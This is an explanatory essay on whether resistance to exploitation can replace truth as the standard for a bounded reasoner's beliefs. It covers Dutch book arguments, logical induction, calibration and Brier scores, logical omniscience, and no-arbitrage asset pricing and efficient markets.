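# Can resistance to exploitation replace truth as the standard for a bounded reasoner?

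## What is an exploitable belief, and why judge beliefs that way?

A belief is exploitable when someone who bets against it can keep making money while never risking more than a limited sum. The idea comes from the philosophy of probability, where Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s treated a person's degree of belief in a claim as the price at which that person would buy or sell a bet on it. They argued that if those prices break the laws of probability, a bettor can put together a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person finds acceptable one by one but that together lose the person money whatever happens. More recent work applies the idea to bounded reasoners, people or machines with too little computing time to work out everything that follows from what they know. Bounded reasoners often cannot meet the usual standard that beliefs should be true or close to the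 truth, so some researchers propose judging their beliefs by how well they stand up to betting.

### A digit too remote to compute

What odds should a bounded reasoner give that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is a 7? The definition of pi fixes the digit, and a long enough calculation would produce it, but no computer will ever take 10¹⁰⁰ steps. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note that, as far as they know, nobody has settled whether a guesser can beat chance on the nth digit in fewer than roughly n steps.

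*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of the output because we did not see the input, which perhaps depended on a coin toss. This uncertainty is empirical, and only observation removes it. If we also know the input but have not had time to work out what the program does with it, our uncertainty is logical, and we can reduce it just by thinking.

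Probability theory handles empirical uncertainty well, but it leaves no room for uncertainty about the digit. Under one of its laws, if A implies B, then A cannot be more probable than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example that it is irrational to be more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "the digit is a 7" follows from arithmetic alone, so any statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the negation. So the laws of probability allow only 1 or 0, and a bounded reasoner has no way to tell which is right.

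Still, some answers seem better than others. Ten per cent looks sensible, because there are ten possible digits and no known reason to favour any. If the reasoner learned only that the digit was odd, 20% would look sensible, since five candidates remain; MacFie (2017) uses the same example in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*. Somebody who felt almost sure of a 9 for no reason would seem a bad reasoner, even if the digit turned out to be a 9. Oesterheld and colleagues apply this intuition to a choice between two options. One pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th *binary* digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Under Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, the reasoner should compute the digit and then choose, but a bounded reasoner cannot do this. If no feasible method predicts the digit better than chance, it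 should surely take the 0.6.

It is harder to explain why that is the right choice, since the digit is already determined. MacFie points out that for a single question the best output is the true answer, so a program that happened to print it would beat every careful method. A standard for bounded reasoners therefore has to judge how a reasoner handles a whole class of questions, so the examples below concern long runs of remote digits.

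### Probabilities as prices

Suppose a share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the sentence probability *p* must then sell shares to anyone, or buy them from anyone, at *p* dollars each. At a price of 10 cents for "this digit is a 7", a buyer could gain 90 cents or lose 10. The obligation to take either side gives the number its meaning, because too high a price attracts sellers and too low a price attracts buyers.

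A trader is a strategy for buying and selling such bets at the prices set by the reasoner's probabilities. It might buy three shares in one sentence at 40 cents each and sell two shares in another at 30 cents each, for a net cost of 60 cents. In Garrabrant and colleagues' setting, a trader can base its orders on the day's prices and all earlier ones.

Some traders can profit without knowing anything about the subject of the bets. Suppose the reasoner prices both "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" at 0.60. A trader sells one share of each for a total of 1.20 dollars, pays out 1 dollar, and keeps 20 cents whatever the digit is. The two prices are incoherent, meaning they violate the laws of probability, which require them to add up to 1.

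A reasoner with coherent prices can lose money too. Suppose it prices "this digit is a 7" at 0.30 for one remote digit after another, and prices the other nine possibilities so that the total is 1. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells one share on each digit takes in 30 cents and pays out 10 cents on average, so after a thousand digits it is about 200 dollars ahead. The trader only has to notice how often sevens come up, without computing any digits. Each 7 costs it 70 cents, so it may lose money at first, but it can limit its risk by deciding beforehand to stop after losing 50 dollars. Its likely gains still grow without limit as it trades on more digits. By contrast, a reasoner who misprices a single digit, and sells one share at that price, loses less than a dollar.

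This trader has found a failure of calibration. A reasoner is calibrated if events that it gives probability *p* happen about a fraction *p* of the time. For example, of a hundred sentences given probability 0.30, about thirty should turn out true. This is a weak requirement, because a reasoner can meet it whether it knows a little or a lot. If one in ten remote digits is a 7, a reasoner is calibrated if it gives every digit a 0.10 probability of being a 7, and also if it correctly gives each one a probability of 0 or 1.

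The Brier score does distinguish these. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.10 scores 0.01 if the digit is not a 7 and 0.81 if it is. Over ten digits with one 7, a constant 0.10 averages 0.09, a constant 0.30 averages 0.13, and perfect knowledge averages 0. The score also rewards honesty, because a forecaster gets the lowest average by reporting the real frequency. If sentences of some kind are true a fraction *y* of the time, a forecast *x* has the average score *y*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *y*)*x*². The derivative of this in *x* is 2(*x* − *y*), so the average is lowest at *x* = *y*.

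### Logical omniscience

The price of 0.10 is safe only against traders who cannot compute the digits either. A trader who could run 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation would buy the share when the digit is a 7, gaining 90 cents, and sell it otherwise, gaining 10 cents, for a risk-free average of 18 cents per digit. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells, writing in 1990, with the general point that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not in order to run a classical Dutch book. A reasoner who wants to be safe from every such bookmaker must therefore know every logical fact.

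Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs. This is far from true of anyone. Most people see at a glance that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to stop and count to tell whether a sum of twenty or thirty ones is even, although they have known everything they need since childhood. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore take a reasoner's beliefs to be the probabilities it has written down by a given day. This excludes anything it could infer with more time but has not yet inferred.

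If omniscience is too much to ask, we can require only that the reasoner be safe from traders with limited computing time. Then 0.10 may again be a good price for a bet that a remote digit is 7, while 0.30 remains a bad one, because traders can easily count how often 7 appears. The logical induction criterion, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, makes this idea precise.

### Models that do not fit

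The usual picture of a rational believer relies on two idealizations, logical omniscience and realizability. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and shifts its trust towards those that predict well. The learning problem is realizable if the learner's hypotheses include the true environment.

A learner can follow Bayes' rule correctly, remain coherent and still be exploited if none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, and gives them equal probability: that it lands heads a quarter of the time, and that it does so three quarters of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of "three quarters", and each tail divides them by three. Because the coin is fair, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails forever, so the learner becomes nearly sure of one hypothesis, then of the other,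 and never settles. When heads are two ahead, the odds are 9 to 1, and the learner's price for a bet that pays $1 if the next toss is heads is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = $0.70. When tails are two ahead, the price is $0.30. The bet is worth $0.50, so a trader who sells it at the high price and buys it at the low one gains an average of 20 cents per trade.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists such endless oscillation among the problems that can follow when realizability fails, along with bad calibration, bad estimates of averages and mistaken causal structure. Even then, the learner's total loss, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what it saw, is guaranteed to exceed that of any hypothesis with prior probability π by at most log(1/π). In the coin example, each prior is one half, so the excess is at most one bit over the entire run of tosses. But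 this guarantees only that the learner does about as well as the better of two bad hypotheses, which may not be very useful.

An obvious remedy is to consider more hypotheses. AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Marcus Hutter, takes this about as far as possible by considering every computable environment and giving simpler ones more weight. But AIXI is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world contains a second agent running AIXI, the true environment falls outside the class that the first agent considers, so results that assume realizability no longer apply. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI explains rational belief only for a reasoner much larger than its world, while every actual reasoner is part of its world and smaller than it. Their objection is not that nobody can run AIXI, since a theory may idealize.

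A 4-bit memory has 16 possible states, while a 10-bit world that includes it has 1,024, so the memory cannot have a separate state for each way the world might be. A complete model of the world would also have to describe the reasoner, including the model itself, and that description would need as much room as the whole reasoner. Adding capacity does not remove the difficulty, because the added capacity is also part of the world. *The World Is Bigger!*, a paper on machines that never stop learning, describes a setting in which being part of its environment constrains an agent, however large the agent grows.

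The size argument rules out a complete, worked-out model of the world, but not a correct model whose consequences haven't been worked out. Worlds may be compressible. A program can contain its own source code, and a universe with simple laws and a simple beginning might have a description short enough to write on a card. Demski and Garrabrant grant that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, yet be able to infer the consequences only very roughly. It would have the right model in the way that we have the right definition of pi but can't simply read off the digit we need. Such an agent would still face logical uncertainty about what its model implies.

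Even unlimited memory and time would not always make a reasoner's beliefs true. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road still under construction, whose builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently, so no map can be accurate.

### Two standards

We can judge a bounded reasoner's beliefs by whether they are exploitable or by how close they come to the truth, or to the real frequencies of events. Philosophers have developed the second approach, truth-tracking, in detail as epistemic utility theory. It scores a state of belief for its purely epistemic value and ignores what the believer gains or loses by acting on it, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from betting arguments. The score depends on how one measures distance from the truth. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes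 two sets of conditions on such a measure, both from 2010, that single out the Brier score.

A bounded reasoner can meet a standard based on truth if the standard allows for its limits. MacFie suggests fixing a limit on computing time and preferring, among the methods that stay within it, the one with the best expected score. This requires a probability distribution over the questions the reasoner will face. Without one, the reasoner would have to prepare for the worst case, where the best policy is to answer 0.5 to every question it cannot solve exactly. That answer scores 0.25 whatever the truth is, and any other answer risks a higher, and so worse, score. In professional mathematics, one might estimate the distribution from the problems that come up, but it is less clear where a reasoner with no true model of its world should get one.

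Non-exploitability doesn't require such a distribution. A reasoner is non-exploitable if no trader with limited computing power could make unlimited money from its prices at limited risk. This standard instead requires choosing a class of traders, and a more powerful class makes it stricter.

There is good reason to expect the two standards to be related, because a trader who profits without limit, like the one who counted sevens, has found a regularity in the truth that the prices don't reflect. If no trader in the class can profit this way, the prices seem to reflect every regularity that such a trader could use. But a price of 0.10 may be safe on every remote digit yet match the truth about none of them. And because only unlimited profit counts as exploitation, a reasoner might be badly wrong about the few sentences that somebody cares about and still pass. Oesterheld and colleagues accept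 a related limit, that no theory can tell people at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In their own theory, if the binary digits of pi look random to a bounded reasoner, it must treat them as even bets in the long run, but not necessarily at first.

People want true beliefs so that they can know particular facts, have probabilities that match frequencies, trust their own later conclusions, and choose well. The question is how much of this a reasoner gets if we know only that no feasible trader will grow rich by trading on its beliefs.

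## What do Dutch book arguments prove?

A Dutch book argument combines an undisputed theorem about prices with a claim about rationality that many philosophers dispute. Ramsey mentioned only in passing that a bettor could make a book against someone who breaks the laws of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a long debate over what he meant to show.

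### The theorem and its converse

As in the example of the odd and even digits, a reasoner who prices both A and not-A at $0.60 pays a bookmaker $1.20 for two bets that each pay $1 if they win, and collects only $1 because exactly one wins. If both prices were $0.40, the bookmaker would buy both bets from the reasoner for $0.80 and collect $1. The reasoner avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to $1.

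The laws of probability require every price to be between 0 and 1 and the price of any sentence that must be true to be 1. They also require prices to add, so if A and B cannot both be true, the price of "A or B" is the price of A plus the price of B. According to the Dutch book theorem, if a reasoner's prices break any of these laws, some set of bets at those prices is sure to lose it money. The proof shows how to construct such bets for each law. A reasoner who pays $1.10 for a bet that pays at most $1 loses at least 10 cents. If it prices a sure truth at 0.95, the bookmaker buys the bet from it for 95 cents and collects $1. If it prices A and B at 0.30 each but "A or B" at only 0.50, the bookmaker sells it the two separate bets for 60 cents and buys the combined bet for 50. Whatever the bookmaker owes on A or B, it gets back on "A or B", so it keeps 10 cents.

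This would be a poor reason to obey the laws if reasoners who obeyed them could be exploited in the same way. But in 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that no finite set of bets at coherent prices loses money in every possible case. As *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out, the proof needs only expected values. If the prices come from a probability function, each bet has an expected gain of zero under that function, and so does any finite set of them. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain, so no such set exists.

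### From a sure loss to irrationality

The theorem is not about belief, so drawing a conclusion about beliefs from it requires three assumptions. The first is that a person who believes A to degree *p* should be willing to buy or sell a bet on A at price *p*. The second is that bets acceptable one at a time are acceptable together. The third is that being open to a sure loss is a failure of reason.

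People's bets often don't match their beliefs. Someone with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. De Finetti wanted small stakes, so that the fear of losing a large sum would not distort the prices, but Ramsey had already remarked that people may not bother with small sums. Combining bets can also change whether someone accepts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might take either of two $2 bets for a chance to buy a magazine, but he won't take both and risk walking home. A defender of the argument can measure the bets in utility, meaning what an outcome is worth to the person, instead of money. This answers the bus example only if utilities add up across bets, and it assumes that the person values a bet by its expected utility. It is unclear why someone with incoherent beliefs should accept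 that rule.

Alan Hájek pointed out that incoherent prices also allow sure gains, which he calls Czech books. A reasoner who prices $1 bets on A and not-A at $0.60 each has to sell at those prices as well as buy. If a customer buys both bets, the reasoner collects $1.20 and pays out $1.00. Czech books therefore seem to be as good a reason to be incoherent as Dutch books are to be coherent. Hájek answers that a reasoner should accept bets that look better than fair as well as those that look exactly fair. Someone who prices both bets at $0.50 would then also sell them at $0.60 and gain 20 cents, but would never buy them at $0.60. Coherent reasoners can therefore make sure gains while avoiding the sure losses.

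Some philosophers think the money is irrelevant. Ramsey also wrote that the choices of a person who broke the laws would depend on the precise form of the offer, which he called absurd. Brian Skyrms takes this to be Ramsey's real argument. A bet on A together with a bet on not-A is just a dollar under another description, but the reasoner in the example values it at $1.20 when it is described as two bets and at $1.00 when it is described as a dollar. On this reading, the bookmaker only reveals the inconsistency, which is there whether or not the reasoner ever bets.

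Colin Howson and Peter Urbach locate the inconsistency in judgments of fairness, since an incoherent reasoner regards as fair a set of bets that cannot all be fair. Christensen (1996) argues in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* that if it is a fault to believe P and disbelieve "P or Q", it seems to be much the same fault to be more confident of P than of "P or Q". He assumes only that a degree of belief sanctions certain bets as fair, whether or not the believer cares about betting. In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), he objects that the usual arguments depend on tying beliefs to preferences, and preferences do not clearly belong to the theory of knowledge.

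These versions probably still depend on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a belief sanctions a bet only together with some view of what the prizes are worth, so the fault may lie in the combination rather than in the belief alone. It concludes that, under idealized assumptions about how beliefs guide the valuing of bets, the argument reveals a defect in how the person evaluates options. That conclusion is reasonable, and it is enough for a machine that must trade at the prices it posts, since such a machine can't refuse a bet or hold back money for something else. But the conclusion then applies to the machine's prices, and it takes a further argument to show that those prices are its beliefs.

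### The same result without bets

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued that accuracy alone is a reason to follow the laws of probability. The earlier reasoner gives 0.60 to both A and not-A. One sentence is true and the other false, so the two Brier scores add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether A is true or false. Forecasts of 0.50 for each would always total 0.50. The reasoner can therefore tell, without learning anything about A, that another pair of forecasts is closer to the truth.

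A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected score only by reporting the probabilities they actually hold. One forecast dominates another if its total score is lower in every possible case. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that under any continuous proper scoring rule, for any finite list of events, every incoherent forecast has a coherent one that dominates it, and no forecast dominates a coherent one. De Finetti had already proved this for the Brier score. The 2007 paper adds up the scores for the separate events, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the domination result to rules that do not have this additive form.

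An example from Predd and colleagues can be applied to the question of how many novels George Eliot wrote. One forecaster gives a probability of 0.60 to "more than six" and 0.90 to "more than five". Another forecaster gives 0.95 and 0.55, which is incoherent because the first claim implies the second, so it cannot be more probable. The table shows their total Brier scores, where lower is better.

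| Number of novels | Forecast 0.60 and 0.90 | Forecast 0.95 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| More than six | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| Exactly six | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| Five or fewer | 1.17 | 1.205 |

The proof is geometric. It treats a forecast as a point with one coordinate for each event, and each possible case as a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the possible cases. For A and not-A, the cases are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the line segment between them. The forecast (0.60, 0.60) lies off this segment, and the nearest point on the segment, (0.50, 0.50), is closer to both ends than (0.60, 0.60) is.

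The same correction also tells a bookmaker what to sell. Each coordinate is too high by 0.10, so the bookmaker sells the reasoner equal amounts of both bets. In fact, the difference between two Brier scores is itself the payoff of a bet. Let *v* be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. Changing the forecast for A from 0.60 to 0.50 improves its score by

(*v* − 0.60)² − (*v* − 0.50)² = 0.2 × (0.55 − *v*),

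which is the profit from selling a fifth of a share in A at 55 cents. The same change for not-A gives the profit from selling a fifth of a share in not-A at the same price. Together the two sales bring in 22 cents and pay out 20, and the sure 2 cents match the sure improvement of 0.02 in the score. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, give a general formula of this kind for a large class of proper scores, with the price of the bet always between the two forecasts.

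For a finite list of events, a forecaster is open to a sure loss exactly when some other forecast is sure to be more accurate. This equivalence can fail for infinite lists. Suppose a lottery has a ticket for every whole number, the winning ticket pays $1, and a reasoner gives each ticket probability 0. The reasoner then treats $0 as a fair price for any ticket, and if it gives them all away, it is certain to owe $1. Yet no other forecast is sure to have a better (lower) Brier score. The reasoner's total score is 1 whichever ticket wins. A rival could beat that in every case only by keeping every ticket's probability above some fixed positive number, which would make the rival's own total infinite. Schervish and colleagues study when the two tests give different results. The sure loss here is theoretical, since nobody can place and settle infinitely many bets.

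Joyce's approach avoids the questions about preferences, but it needs an assumption about how to measure distance from the truth. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, forecasts of 0.60 for both A and not-A would total 1.00 whether or not A was true, and no coherent pair of forecasts would do better in both cases. Predd and colleagues show why one might reject that score. A forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.48 if she reports 0.60, and a lower, and so better, score of 0.47 if she exaggerates to 0.65.

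### Coherent and wrong

Only some coherent forecasts, such as 0.50 for both A and not-A, are sure to beat the incoherent forecast above, so the accuracy result does not show that coherent forecasts are better in general. If A is true, the coherent forecast of 0.10 for A and 0.90 for not-A scores 1.62, about three times as bad as the incoherent forecast's 0.52.

Experience does not always correct a coherent forecaster either. Suppose someone is certain that a coin lands heads 1% of the time and that its tosses are independent, but the coin has two heads. Because the forecaster regards the tosses as independent, past tosses are no evidence about the next one, and Bayes' rule leaves the price of heads at one cent even after a thousand heads in a row. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.98 on every toss, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.50 would score.

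No bookmaker can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, because any bet on heads would lose if the coin landed tails, which the forecaster considers possible. But a trader who buys one share in heads before each toss makes 99 cents every time, and it can limit its risk as the trader who counted sevens did. The theorem doesn't rule out this exploitation, because it covers only losses that are certain in advance, and this trader profits from a pattern it had to discover.

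### Logical omniscience

Coherence is too weak a standard for coins, and the remote digits of pi showed that it is also too strong for a bounded reasoner. When arithmetic settles a question, only one case is possible. If the digit is a 7, a reasoner who prices a bet on 7 at 0.10 can be Dutch-booked with a single bet, and a forecast of 1 dominates that price because it scores better in the only possible case. For such questions, avoiding sure loss and tracking the truth are the same standard.

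The view that a Dutch book reveals inconsistency fits this case badly. A bookmaker who exploits prices of 0.60 on both A and not-A needs to know only the prices, whereas one who exploits the price of 0.10 has to know the digit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar contrast to separate incoherence from ignorance of fact, and by that test the mispriced digit looks like ignorance. The encyclopedia also notes that a person forced to post odds on a sentence known to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood might do better to pick 1 or 0 blindly. Any price in between will certainly lose to a well-informed bookmaker, but it may reflect the person's evidence much better.

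Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, raised the difficulty in 1967. He observed that a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize is worth. Ian Hacking responded the same year by proposing to count as possible any case the reasoner has not yet excluded, even one that logic forbids.

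Daniel Garber took up the problem in 1983 because of a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1915 Einstein derived the extra shift from general relativity. Physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But under Bayes' rule, a fact everyone already knows cannot raise the probability of anything. The physicists had learned that the theory implied the fact, which a logically omniscient reasoner would have known from the start. Garber let the reasoner treat "this theory implies that fact" as a simple sentence with its own probability, so the reasoner could learn it like any other sentence.

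Garber's reasoner still has to be certain of every tautology, that is, every sentence that is true no matter which of its simplest parts are true. A reader's comment on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, gives an argument that shows how demanding this is. A bookmaker offers a bet on each of *n* statements of the form "p and not-q and r". Each bet costs $1 and pays *n* + 1 dollars if its statement is true. Buying them all costs *n* dollars, so the buyer is sure to profit exactly when, whatever the facts, at least one of the statements is true. Nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether this condition holds, so a bookmaker with limited computing power may fail to recognize a Dutch book.

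In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) develops Hacking's idea for both the betting argument and the accuracy argument. In both, an option is irrational if another is better in every possible world, so the result depends on which worlds we include. Pettigrew includes the personally possible worlds, meaning those that the reasoner's experience, reasoning and other thinking have not excluded. His example is a student who has just learned truth tables and meets Peirce's law, "if ((if p then q) implies p), then p". The law is a tautology, but the student seems perfectly rational if they are unsure of it at first and grow more confident with each of the four rows. Until they finish the table, a world in which the law fails is still personally possible, so a bet that would lose in that world is not a sure win.

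The standard risks becoming too easy to meet. A reasoner who has not excluded worlds where A and not-A are both true can price a $1 bet on each at $0.60 without facing a sure loss, because the two bets together might pay $2. A reasoner who never thinks excludes no worlds, so almost any prices will meet the standard. Pettigrew therefore needs a separate account of when ignorance is a fault. He bases it on I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Thinking is free for a reasoner with unlimited computation and memory, so Pettigrew still requires omniscience of it. A bounded reasoner must use limited computation and memory to think, and may have good reason to stop.

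### How incoherent?

If nobody can be fully coherent, it would help to know how far from coherence someone is. Prices of 0.51 on both A and not-A are surely less bad than prices of 0.99 on both. In the late 1990s Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed to measure incoherence by the sure loss. Because a bookmaker can double the loss by doubling the stakes, they divide it by the amount at risk. At prices of 0.60 on both, the reasoner pays $1.20 for two bets with $1 prizes and is sure to lose 20 cents. That loss is one sixth of what the reasoner puts up, or one quarter of the 80 cents the bookmaker adds to cover the $2 in possible prizes.

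The philosopher Julia Staffel objected in 2015 that such rates can hide how widespread the incoherence is. A reasoner who prices both sides of one question at 0.60 has the same rate as one who does so on a hundred separate questions, because the loss and the sum at risk grow in proportion. One can instead cap the stake on each sentence at $1 and measure the total guaranteed loss, which is 20 cents for one question and $20 for a hundred. This loss equals the smallest total change in prices that would restore coherence.

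Reducing incoherence can make forecasts less accurate. Moving both forecasts from 0.60 straight towards 0.50 improves the Brier score at every step, whether or not A is true, but moving to 0.10 for A and 0.90 for not-A makes the score much worse if A is true. Whether more coherent forecasters predict better in practice is an empirical question.

These measures also need a list of possible cases, so logical facts distort them. Suppose again that the remote digit is a 7, and that a careful reasoner prices a bet on each of the ten digits at 0.10. With $1 stakes, an omniscient bookmaker buys the bet on 7 and sells the other nine, for a guaranteed profit of $1.80. A reasoner who guessed 7 for no reason and priced it at 1.00 would lose nothing, so these measures would count that reasoner as perfectly coherent.

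## Do prices without arbitrage reveal real probabilities?

Prices that allow no arbitrage behave mathematically like probabilities, but they need not match the real chances of events. An arbitrage is a set of trades that costs nothing, cannot lose money and may make some. If a dollar costs 1 euro in New York and 0.999 euros in Frankfurt, a trader can buy dollars in Frankfurt, sell them in New York and keep the difference. These trades raise the price in Frankfurt and lower it in New York until the opportunity is gone, so economists usually assume that a busy market offers almost no arbitrage.

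### The fundamental theorem of asset pricing

The first fundamental theorem of asset pricing is the financial counterpart of the Dutch book theorem. Its simplest form concerns a market with finitely many possible outcomes, or states. Such a market allows no arbitrage exactly when the states can be given positive probabilities that make each asset's price equal its expected discounted price at the next date. To discount a price is to divide it by what one dollar in the bank would have grown to by then. Delbaen and Schachermayer (2006), in *The Mathematics of Arbitrage*, credit this version to Michael Harrison and Stanley Pliska, who published it in 1981.

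Suppose a stock costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 tomorrow, and the interest rate is zero. If *q* is the pricing probability of a rise, the theorem requires

120*q* + 90(1 − *q*) = 100,

so *q* = 1/3. The real chance of a rise does not appear in the equation.

The same *q* also gives the price of other assets. An option to buy the stock tomorrow for $100 will be worth $20 if the stock rises and nothing if it falls, so its price should be a third of $20, or about $6.67. Anyone can copy the option for $6.67 of their own money by borrowing $60 and buying two thirds of a share for $66.67. The holding will be worth $80 if the stock rises and $60 if it falls, which leaves $20 or nothing after the loan is repaid. The price should be $6.67 even if the real chance of a rise is one half, which makes the option's average payoff $10. If the option sold for $10, a trader could sell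 it, buy the copy, and keep $3.33 whether the stock rose or fell.

One direction of the proof uses the same expected-value argument that showed coherent prices are safe from Dutch books. Trades at these prices have zero expected gain, but trades that never lose and that gain in some state with positive weight would have a positive expected gain, so arbitrage is impossible.

The converse has a geometric proof. A trader who borrows $100 to buy one share gains $20 if the price rises and loses $10 if it falls, which we can plot as the point (20, −10). The trader can reach any point on the line through (20, −10) and the origin by trading more or fewer shares, or by selling instead of buying. An arbitrage would be a point on this line, other than the origin, with no negative coordinate, and there is none. The line therefore has a perpendicular direction whose coordinates are both positive. Scaled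 to add up to 1, these coordinates are (1/3, 2/3), the pricing probabilities. With more states and more assets, the line becomes a higher-dimensional space, and Delbaen and Schachermayer use a theorem about separating convex sets to find the perpendicular direction.

Requiring positive weights makes this condition slightly stricter than avoiding a Dutch book. Suppose the stock could go to $120 or stay at $100. A price of $100 then requires *q* = 0. Someone who borrows $100 to buy the stock cannot lose and may gain $20. This is an arbitrage, but it isn't a Dutch book, because the other side breaks even if the stock stays at $100.

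Ruling out arbitrage does not always determine even the pricing probabilities. If the stock may go to $120, stay at $100 or fall to $90, the only requirement is that the pricing probability of a fall be twice that of a rise. The probability of a rise can then be anything between 0 and 1/3, so the option can have any price between $0 and $6.67.

### Risk premiums

If the stock had an even chance of reaching $120, it would be worth $105 on average, yet it costs only $100. The same $100 in the bank would remain $100. Schachermayer, in *The Notion of Arbitrage and Free Lunch in Mathematical Finance*, explains that a risky investment should on average do better than a safe one. Most investors dislike risk, so they buy the stock only if they expect to earn extra. This extra return is the risk premium, here 5%.

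A pricing probability therefore combines how likely a state is with how much people value a dollar in that state. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, pricing probabilities of 1/3 for the rise and 2/3 for the fall mean that investors value an extra dollar after a fall twice as much as one after a rise, perhaps because they will be poorer then. A real 80% chance of a rise would fit the same price if they valued a dollar after a fall eight times as much as one after a rise, so we cannot separate the two factors from the price alone.

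Delbaen and Schachermayer point out that moving from real to pricing probabilities can change the odds but not which events are impossible. Someone who thinks the stock has a 10% chance of rising and someone who thinks it has a 90% chance will agree that a price of $100 allows no arbitrage. Only someone who thinks the stock cannot fall, or cannot rise, will disagree. So we can't infer real frequencies from the absence of arbitrage, which depends only on which events are possible.

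Prices without arbitrage can also leave room for exploitation. Suppose the stock rises by 20% or falls by 10% in every period, with even chances each time. A trader who starts with $50 and keeps it all in the stock can never lose more than $50. One rise and one fall multiply the trader's money by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so in the long run it almost certainly grows without limit. There is still no arbitrage over any fixed number of periods, since the stock might fall every time. A bounded reasoner whose prices contained a lasting premium like this one would be exploitable, even though its prices were coherent.

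### Efficient markets

Market efficiency is a stronger claim than the absence of arbitrage. In the survey *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), the economist Eugene Fama called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. If everybody knew that the $100 stock had a 90% chance of rising, its future price would average $117. The $100 price would still allow no arbitrage, but it would hardly reflect what everybody knew, unless investors demanded a 17% premium.

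Fama conceded that his definition was too general to test. He made it more precise by requiring that, given the available information, an asset's actual return equal its expected return on average. But this is true of any expected value, so the claim has content only when combined with a theory of what return investors require. A test of efficiency is therefore also a test of that theory. If the $100 stock earns 5% on average, the market may be inefficient, or 5% may be the normal reward for the risk.

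Efficiency is also relative to a body of information. According to Econlib, an economics reference site, Fama distinguished three forms. In a weak-form efficient market, nobody can predict future returns from past returns or other market data. The semistrong form covers all public information, and the strong form adds private information. The economist Burton Malkiel's 1992 definition, which Franzoni (2026) quotes in lecture slides, is close to a betting standard. Under this definition, if a market is efficient with respect to some information, nobody can make economic profits by trading on that information.

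Michael Jensen's 1978 version of the claim was that prices reflect information only up to the point where acting on more of it would cost as much as it gained. In 2004 Allan Timmermann and Clive Granger added that efficiency depends on which forecasting models traders have and how they search among them. A pattern that nobody could have found with the computers of 1960 therefore does not show that the market was inefficient then. This standard is close to judging a bounded reasoner by whether a limited class of traders can exploit it.

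### Why mispricing survives

In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that perfectly efficient markets are impossible if information is costly. Suppose it costs $1,000 to study a company, and the share price already reflects everything the study could reveal. Nobody can recover the $1,000, so nobody does the study, and the price can't reflect its findings. But then the first person to do the study can profit. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough to pay the people who correct them. In *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (1991), the sequel to his survey, Fama accepted that the strong version of the efficient market hypothesis requires information and trading to cost nothing, and he called that version surely false.

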